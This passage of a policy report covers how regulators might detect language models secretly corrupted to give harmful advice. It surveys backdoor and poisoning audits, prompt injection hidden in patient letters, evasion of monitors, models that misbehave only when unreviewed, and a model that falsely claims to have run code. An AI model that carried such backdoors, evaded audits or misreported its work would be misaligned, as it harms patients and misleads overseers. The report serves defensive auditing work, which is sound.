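Inspection found harmful examples in all three training sets, although the fixed questions had almost entirely failed on the models trained on them. One flagged conversation about political violence is enough to start an investigation.

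Corrupted medical advice would be harder to spot. Alber and colleagues replaced only one token in 100,000, so a random sample of 100 passages would almost certainly contain nothing harmful. An AI could read the whole collection, but in each of Lamerton and Roger's samples the AI reader also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, a rate that would produce about 20,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. It might also give a low rating to a false sentence about two drugs, because the sentence doesn't look worrying. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can design data to evade monitoring entirely.

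Searching by topic would work better. If the data for the final stage of training contained a million examples and 100 of them mentioned both drugs, a pharmacist could read those 100 in about a day and check them against a drug-interaction database. A program could do the same for every other pair in the database, so nobody would have to suspect a particular pair first.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

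Many companies build their products by fine-tuning a model whose weights are public. An auditor can then examine what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and translate the difference into a ranked list of words. Their best method ranked a word naming the planted behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

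The paper does not present this as a complete detector. Its scoring relied on knowing the right word in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to recognize that word in the list. In the running example, the list might include the name of the favoured drug, but it might also include many other drug names if the company had also trained the model on ordinary medical text. An attacker can also disguise the change. One disguise defeated the methods that compare answers or activations, another defeated those that compare weights, and no single method resisted both.

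In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary questions, then look for other questions on which the two still differ. The public model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour from the ordinary questions, so the largest differences tend to appear on questions close to the trigger. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, and the public model can come from another developer.

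They ranked 518 groups of questions this way for each suspect model. For eight models with planted triggers, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 means that the most relevant groups all came first. A random order would score about 0.01 to 0.02. Such a ranking would help reviewers who have to choose 500 topics to test. But the method can only rank the questions it is given, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A regulator would need a much larger set, perhaps starting with one group per drug.

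White-box access helps less without a clean model or training data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave auditors the weights of about 800 corrupted models and told them which behaviour to look for. Automated methods that had to construct the trigger never found it. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random words and word fragments, one at a time, and identified the trigger wherever the corruption was effective. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list, so this result shows only that a tester will recognize the trigger after trying it. It also offers little help when the trigger is an ordinary topic and the behaviour is a wrong answer that looks normal.

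IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on the general problem of trojans in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and degrades badly on large ones. It describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge because there are too many possible inputs to search. It also reports that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, so a real anomaly in the weights would not prove that somebody had planted it.

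### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for bringing out hidden behaviour without the trigger. The method trains the suspect model on blatant examples of the feared behaviour, but lets the training change only a small share of the model's adjustable numbers, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some narrow setting needs little change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has more to learn. If training can change all the numbers, both models learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

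The first test of this method used five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. One of the five faults, leaving out a clear risk, resembles the missing drug warning. Ten conventional attacks, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones. When the training could change 5% of the adjustable numbers, the faulty model in all five pairs showed the behaviour more strongly than the sound one.

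The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original model, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose those seven because the models showed their hidden behaviour clearly, which probably made the task easier. A more natural test used Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. For that habit, changing 5% of the model's adjustable numbers produced 64% of the effect of full training. The same method produced none of the effect for two habits that an earlier search had not found in the model.

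For the running example, a regulator could write a few hundred answers that wrongly call dangerous combinations safe, then compare how quickly the suspect model and a trusted one learn them. If the suspect model learned the false answers about one combination unusually fast, a pharmacist could question it about that combination. The computing required looks manageable for small models, though a large commercial model would need far more. Each run on the five pairs took between 14 and 89 minutes on one specialist chip, so testing 500 topics once on two models would take roughly 230 to 1,480 hours of chip time.

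This is still a proposal, since Kane and colleagues tested general habits rather than an individual false fact. The auditor must also supply examples of the suspected behaviour, and the method doesn't reveal what triggers it. The researchers have not established how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm, so a regulator should treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further. Suppliers that already sell fine-tuning over the internet could adapt the service for such audits without handing over their models' weights.

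### Reading a medical model's internal state

Another November 2026 study, *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues), used a publicly available "verbalizer", an AI model trained to describe a model's activations in ordinary language. A separate AI judge then read either the description or the model's answer, without seeing the original question, and decided whether somebody had manipulated the model.

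In the test closest to the running example, Google's Gemma 3 had to recommend a treatment for high blood pressure. The patient's letter or image contained hidden instructions to prefer nifedipine and aspirin and to present the choice as neutral clinical judgement.

| Where and how the instruction was hidden | Cases flagged from the internal state | Cases flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, as a style guide | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
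| Letter, as a forged system command | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Image, as a style guide | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Image, as a forged system command | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

The model's internal state was more informative than its answers in every case. With the letters, the answers were even less informative than the table suggests, because 11 of the 12 flagged answers openly cited a prescribing note. But the method did worst against the most effective attack, a forged command in a letter. This attack made the model recommend nifedipine in all 50 cases, and the judge flagged only seven of them. On Meta's Llama 3.3, it flagged six of 50, the same number as when there was no manipulation.

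In this study, the model was processing a hidden instruction as it answered, and the verbalizer could detect traces of that instruction. But a corrupted advice model whose preference for a drug is built into its weights has no instruction to process, and its internal state might look like that of a model that is simply mistaken. Hauke and colleagues leave the study of altered models to future research.

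The method would also raise false alarms. The judge flagged Gemma's internal state in about 2% of cases on unmanipulated letters, and at that rate a million answers a month would produce 20,000 flags. Checking every answer would also take a lot of computation, because the method needs a separate description for each word fragment. It would suit a regulator better as a follow-up on a few hundred answers about a suspicious topic.

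### Starting from a suspicion

The fixed techniques in the secret-loyalty study worked only when auditors knew whom the model favoured. A regulator can often work out who might benefit from bad advice, because drug makers, fund managers and frequent defendants have identifiable commercial interests.

Suppose a medical regulator suspects a manufacturer with 15 drugs on the market, each with 30 known dangerous interactions. The regulator would then have 450 drug pairs to test, instead of the 499,500 possible among 1,000 drugs. At six answers per pair, reviewers would read 2,700 answers and have a 96% chance of catching the fault in the running example, if they suspected the right company and the model did not recognize the test. If they read 2,700 answers chosen at random instead, the chance would be about 11%.

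With the other methods, auditors can also use the suspicion to choose which examples to write for limited-parameter fine-tuning, which names to look for in a list of changed words, and which passages to pull from the training data. In the pension example, they would start with any text that compares the provider's own two funds, and in the legal one, with every training example that states a deadline for a type of claim that large companies often face.

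If the regulator has no specific suspicion, examining the training data is a better use of effort, because a program can check every statement about drugs or deadlines against a reference source without anyone having to ask the model the right question. This assumes that the developer still has the data and provides all of it. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the harmful part.

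### Small models with artificial faults

Most of these results come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Lamerton and Roger's largest model had 32 billion parameters, the AuditBench results in the table come from a model with 70 billion, and Petrowitsch and colleagues used one with 4 billion. Researchers planted nearly all the faults through brief fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning changes a small part of the model in a readable way, so these faults may be easier to find than those that emerge more gradually.

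In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in medical models, including one that recommended lower doses to Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models after seeing ten biased answers, which put it in roughly the position of a regulator with ten good complaints. It was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. White-box tools helped it identify the racial bias, but one of them made it worse at identifying the age bias.

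The side effects of planting the bias also affected how strongly it showed up inside the models. Models with the race bias showed more internal signs of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias showed fewer if they had remained better at ordinary conversation. A regulator therefore can't apply a simple correction for these side effects to laboratory success rates. Before relying on any method, it should ask independent experts to plant a narrow fault, such as wrong advice about one drug, fund or legal deadline, in the kind of model that firms use, and see whether its auditors find it.

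### Who can compel access

No medical, financial or legal regulator appears to have a clear, routine power to obtain a foundation model's weights from its developer. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has the nearest equivalent. According to the Commission's AI Act page *Article 92*, the office can evaluate such a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

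The Act doesn't mention weights by name. The draft of the detailed rules mentioned both weights and access to the computers that host the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The recitals to the adopted regulation, on EUR-Lex, repeat the Act's reference to source code. A medical regulator would still have to persuade the AI Office to act, and the office may not see 70 wrong answers a month about two drugs as a systemic risk.

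Medical regulators have the most leverage of the three because they can require approval before sale. The FDA can ask a device maker how it trained the model and withhold authorization if the answer is inadequate. It has much less power over a foundation model developer that makes no devices, and the proposed master file would be voluntary. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would also give European authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems and let notified bodies examine the trained model if other checks proved insufficient. These powers would begin only once the postponed high-risk rules apply. None of them would cover an American drug-interaction checker that falls outside device law.

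Financial regulators can demand information from the firms they supervise, and the FCA can require an expert review of a firm. A pension provider that fine-tuned a model itself could hand over the training data and perhaps the altered weights. If a supplier did the fine-tuning, the regulator's access depends largely on the supplier's contract with the firm. EU rules on digital resilience require financial firms to secure rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support critical functions. It is unclear whether those rights cover a model's weights, and firms would be wise to settle this before signing.

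Legal regulators are in the weakest position to audit a model, because a small law firm that subscribes to a chatbot cannot give them the model's weights or training data.

Independent experts could test the model on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. The developer would not have to share its weights, which would protect trade secrets and make voluntary cooperation more likely. The experts would still have to compare hashes of the tested and deployed weights to make sure that the developer had not given them a clean copy.

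## Investigations, insiders and company records

No regulator appears to have brought a case over an AI model that somebody corrupted to give bad advice. But investigators have exposed companies that secretly skewed other products. The closest precedent is Practice Fusion, a US health-records company that took money from an opioid maker, because its software worked normally for most purposes but was biased on one subject.

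### The Practice Fusion alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its records software for free and earned money from drug companies, partly by selling them sponsored alerts. The alerts suggested a test or treatment while a doctor had a patient's record open. They were legal if they followed medical guidelines.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes how one of these alerts came about. Practice Fusion began talks in 2013 with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. They first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped the idea and designed an alert to sell more opioids. Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion's sales staff estimated that an alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. One employee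 wrote that the goal was to "sell it as a study".

Purdue paid $959,700, and its marketing staff helped design the alert. In January 2016 one of them asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, a long-acting form that Purdue sold. In March, new federal guidelines advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and to start with short-acting opioids if they used opioids. Staff at both companies read the guidelines but left them out of the alert.

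It went live on 6 July 2016 and had three parts:

1. It prompted the doctor to record a pain score.
2. If the patient had repeatedly scored four or more out of ten, or had chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. It then asked for a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

The alert's menu listed its options alphabetically, with opioids alongside physical therapy, surgery and referral to a specialist, and every option was right for some patients. The bias came from prompting doctors to reconsider pain so often, and from listing a drug for severe, long-lasting pain as the equal of safer treatments. By spring 2019 the alert had appeared more than 230 million times. *Dark Patterns, Electronic Medical Records, and the Opioid Epidemic* (Capurro and Velloso, 2021) uses the case as an example of a "dark pattern", a screen design that manipulates its users.

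### Who noticed

The Statement of Facts mentions no doctor, certifier or adverse event report that raised a concern about the alert. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) quotes a dermatologist who had used the software for five years and did not recall seeing the alert.

In its criminal charges, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) put the alerts' effect at tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Even 100,000 would be only one extra prescription for every 2,300 alerts, so a doctor who wrote one would have had no reason to think the software was responsible.

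The software also held a federal certificate, but the certification criteria covered functions such as exporting patient records. Nothing in the court papers suggests that a certifier assessed the alert's medical merits. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* that the company misled its certifier about the export function. The company settled that allegation without a finding of liability.

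Some people at Purdue had doubts. In April 2016 a Purdue doctor listed concerns about the project, including "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". In December a Purdue lawyer considered pausing it because it had not gone through proper legal review. Practice Fusion then supplied documents for a review, but they did not explain the project's commercial purpose. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. An examiner who read only the contract and the review file would have seen what looked like a respectable medical project.

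The two companies also publicly presented a poster reporting that the share of treatment plans involving opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They left out actual prescriptions of extended-release opioids, although Practice Fusion had told Purdue privately that doctors were shifting towards them. A regulator that lets a company choose how to measure its own product could be misled in the same way.

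### The effect on prescribing

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with about 52,000 similar doctors in the same areas who used other products. They used Medicare prescription records from 2013 to 2021.

While the alert was active, Practice Fusion's users made 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids a year than they would have had they followed the other doctors' trend, or about 0.8 extra claims per doctor. Their prescriptions for short-acting opioids did not change significantly, which fits the alert's purpose.

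A regulator that watched only the totals would have seen an improvement. Opioid prescribing was falling nationally, and the average number of long-acting opioid claims fell from 16.2 to 13.7 a year among Practice Fusion's users and from 17.5 to 13.9 among other doctors. The effect appeared only when Li and Zhou compared doctors by software vendor.

The comparison was possible because a federal subsidy programme had recorded which doctor used which software. If the estimate is right, a study with half as many doctors would still have had about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The government therefore had the data it needed to find the alert years earlier, but nobody seems to have thought of making the comparison. There appears to be no similar public record of which doctors use which AI model.

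The harm also continued after the alert ended, with a gap in long-acting claims of 11.6% from 2019 to 2021. Li and Zhou attribute this to doctors' habits. The gap was similar among doctors who had moved or changed employer and so had new patients, which suggests that it wasn't caused by addicted patients returning to the same doctors. It was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention, while state limits on opioid prescribing made no meaningful difference. A regulator that removes a corrupted model should therefore also tell the model's users exactly what it got wrong.

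### How prosecutors found the scheme

Christina Nolan, the US attorney for Vermont, announced the case in January 2020. She said investigators in her office had discovered it but did not say how (Ring 2020, *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*). Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, traced most of the steps that led them to it.

The investigation of Practice Fusion grew out of a lawsuit over an unrelated death. Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013, and her husband sued her doctor. The medical record showed that the doctor had ordered a brain scan that never took place. Owen Foster, a government lawyer defending the clinic, suspected the clinic's records software, made by eClinicalWorks. His suspicion led to a fraud case against eClinicalWorks and then to investigations of other vendors, including Practice Fusion.

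The Vermont office sent Practice Fusion its first formal demand for documents in March 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims*. The inquiry covered the software's certification as well as kickbacks. Practice Fusion had received six civil demands and health-care subpoenas by January 2019, and a grand jury subpoena that March, according to JD Supra. No whistleblower had filed a lawsuit, as Dorsey & Whitney note in *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth of Government's Effort*. The document or witness that first revealed the payments for the opioid alert has still not been made public.

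The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) records that the company repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit the documents it handed over. In late 2018, prosecutors made part of the investigation covert. The company began to cooperate only after they told it, in spring 2019, that they were ready to bring charges. By then, the alert had stayed active for about two years after the first demand.

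Steven Mack, Practice Fusion's main contact with Purdue, admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*). In 2024 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation and a $20,000 fine (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine*, 2024).

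The investigators were skilled and persistent, but also lucky. The alert might have run for much longer without an unrelated lawsuit and a lawyer who wondered about a missing scan.

### The settlement and the oversight body

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million and admitted taking the kickback. The civil part of the settlement also covered allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts, which the company did not admit. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020. Its chairman acknowledged in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase opioid sales, as Donoghue reports in *Vermont plays big part in $5 billion fine for Purdue Pharma*. In April 2026 a federal court ordered Purdue to pay more than $5 billion in criminal penalties for this and other offences.

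The settlement also required an independent oversight body to approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. The US attorney's office would select the body for a three-year term, according to a filing by the parent company, now called Veradigm (2020). Practice Fusion had to publish its internal documents, more than 400 of which went online, and keep every version of its code used for government testing or certification. Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020) lists these terms.

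The first oversight body resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had not given it enough access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of its expenses and had not hired a replacement. The company denied breaking the agreement, but in March 2022 it accepted a $200,000 fine and an 11-week extension, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

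Prior approval makes sense for alerts with a declared sponsor. It would be less effective against a corrupted advice model, because the sponsor would be secret and reviewers would have no separate screen or contract to inspect. A similar body for AI would need to see every change that could affect the model's advice and the company's dealings with anyone who might benefit.

### Implants, diesel cars and an automated adviser

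The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the company regularly, but it announced its visits, and staff hid the industrial silicone and the related paperwork beforehand. Surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In March 2010 French inspectors visited the factory and found the unapproved material. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants, and the company's founder later went to prison.

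Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized the standard emissions test from signs such as steering wheel movement. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted far more pollution on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Two Volkswagens emitted five to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted to the software in September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its new models.

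Unlike the other products, Charles Schwab's automated adviser had a suspicious feature that was public. It kept large cash holdings, which competitors criticized from the start. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees, and it took an SEC investigation to obtain the company's own data on what the cash cost clients.

| Product | Hidden fault | Routine checks it passed | Duration | What exposed it |
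|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion's alert | Promoted a sponsor's opioids | Federal software certification; doctors' judgement | Almost 3 years | A fraud investigation that began with another vendor |
| PIP's implants | Unapproved industrial silicone | Announced audits by a certifier | About 9 years | Reports of ruptures, then an inspection |
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Lower emissions only during tests | Official laboratory tests | About 7 years | Independent tests on the road |
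| Schwab's automated adviser | Undisclosed cost of holding cash | Public filings; clients' own statements | More than 3 years | An SEC investigation of internal data |

Routine checks failed in all four cases, and outsiders succeeded when they examined something the company had not prepared for them. For PIP and Volkswagen, this was the product itself. A regulator could examine an AI model in the same way by asking it questions that don't look like a test. For Practice Fusion and Schwab, the decisive evidence was in company files, because the alert and the portfolios looked defensible on their own.

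Any such list omits undetected cases, so four successes are weak evidence of how often investigators succeed. The durations are misleading too, because they leave out faults that are still hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of accounting and securities frauds normally come to light. They studied companies that had to change auditors after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and so faced extra scrutiny. The share detected could be lower for a corrupted model, which leaves no false accounts for a new auditor to find.

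### Compulsory demands for records

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. In US fraud cases, prosecutors can issue civil investigative demands, which work similarly, without first filing a lawsuit. In criminal fraud cases, a grand jury can issue subpoenas. The SEC can subpoena firms and individuals. In Britain, once the FCA opens a formal investigation, it can demand information even from companies it does not supervise. The SRA can require documents from solicitors and their firms, but it would usually need a court order to obtain them from a model's developer.

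Investigators can use these powers to get evidence that a technical audit cannot, such as a sales forecast or a message explaining the purpose of a change. The main limitation is that they need a reason to start and some idea of what to ask for. A demand for every change that affected advice about two named drugs would be much easier to answer and check than a demand for "all records about model safety", which could produce millions of pages without the one training file that matters.

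In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

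Nothing in these reports suggests that the FTC suspects either company of planting bad advice, but the inquiry shows that a US regulator can demand an AI developer's internal safety records under existing law. Such a demand could reveal a strange cluster of wrong answers if the company's staff had noticed it and recorded it as an incident.

### Rewards and protection for insiders

An employee who knows about a corrupted model can tell a regulator what triggers the wrong advice, which would save the regulator most of the work described in earlier sections. US law offers some insiders a large reward for doing so.

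Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding the government. The person files the suit under seal so that the government can investigate before the company finds out. The government then decides whether to take over the case. If it does and wins, the person normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

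The eClinicalWorks case shows that this system can work but can also be slow. Brendan Delaney, a former New York City IT employee, sued in 2011 over software faults that affected prisoners at the Rikers Island jail. The government declined to join, and the suit stalled. Prosecutors acted on his information only years later, after Foster's investigation revived the case. The company eventually settled for $155 million, of which Delaney received $30 million, or about 19%.

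Rewards seem to bring more insiders forward. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where False Claims Act suits are common, but 14% in industries where such suits were not available.

The law would fit the medical example well if the drug's maker had paid for the wrong answers, because Medicare would be buying some of the prescriptions. It would not normally cover the pension or legal examples, where the victims are private savers and claimants. An American employee who knew about the pension model might instead use the SEC's programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties in securities cases where they exceed $1 million. British law protects many whistleblowers from retaliation, but the FCA has not traditionally paid them.

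Whistleblower protection for AI company staff is patchy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced models if they report a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The medical model seriously harms about 21 people a year, one at a time, so an engineer who reported it would probably have to rely on more general laws against retaliation. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover a wider range of dangers, but it does not appear to have passed. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

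Even good protection helps only if someone comes forward. The Statement of Facts identifies six Practice Fusion employees involved in the alert, and others must have known something about it, yet none of them filed a whistleblower suit.

### Proving intent in a model

A regulator can often order a company to correct or withdraw a dangerous product without proving that anyone meant to cause harm, and some US rules for investment advisers cover negligence as well as deliberate deception. Regulators should use these powers first, because users keep getting wrong answers while lawyers dispute intent. Intent still matters for criminal charges and for deciding whether to trust the company's other products.

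The case against Practice Fusion combined several pieces of evidence, any one of which might have had an innocent explanation: the payments, the emails about sales, the marketing staff's edits to the alert and the guidelines ignored in the project.

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to those edits is the training data. A file of 500 invented conversations that all describe one dangerous drug combination as safe would be hard to explain as an accident, especially if the company's other data described the danger correctly. Change records would show who added the file, who approved the training and when.

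Investigators can use saved versions of the model to narrow their search of the company's records. They could ask saved versions 20 questions about the two drugs to find when the warnings stopped. If the fault persisted once it appeared, they would need to test only four of 16 versions, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. They could then concentrate on the people, payments and messages from the few weeks when the warnings stopped. Regulators therefore have a good reason to require developers to keep old versions, just as the settlement required Practice Fusion to keep old code.

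The amount of evidence depends on who corrupted the model.

| Evidence | Company scheme | Lone insider | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Files that staff wrote or ordered for the purpose | A similar file, perhaps deleted afterwards | False text on public web pages, mixed with ordinary data |
| Change records | Approvals by several people | One person's login | An ordinary download by honest staff |
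| Payments | Contracts, invoices and budgets | Transfers to a private account | Nothing in the developer's accounts |
| Messages | Plans and discussions between colleagues | Private messages, or none | Only on the attacker's own devices |

A company scheme leaves more evidence than an engineer acting alone does, because the people involved have to persuade, instruct and pay each other. It also has more potential witnesses. If each of ten people who knew about it had an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 40%. When an engineer acts alone, no colleague knows enough to report it.

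An honest developer can partly make up for this, since it has good reason to hand over its logs and help identify a rogue employee. But if the attack came from outside, the developer's records may show only that it collected a false web page along with millions of others. Investigators would have to trace whoever published the page, possibly in another country, and prove that this person meant to corrupt a model and was not just wrong about the drugs.
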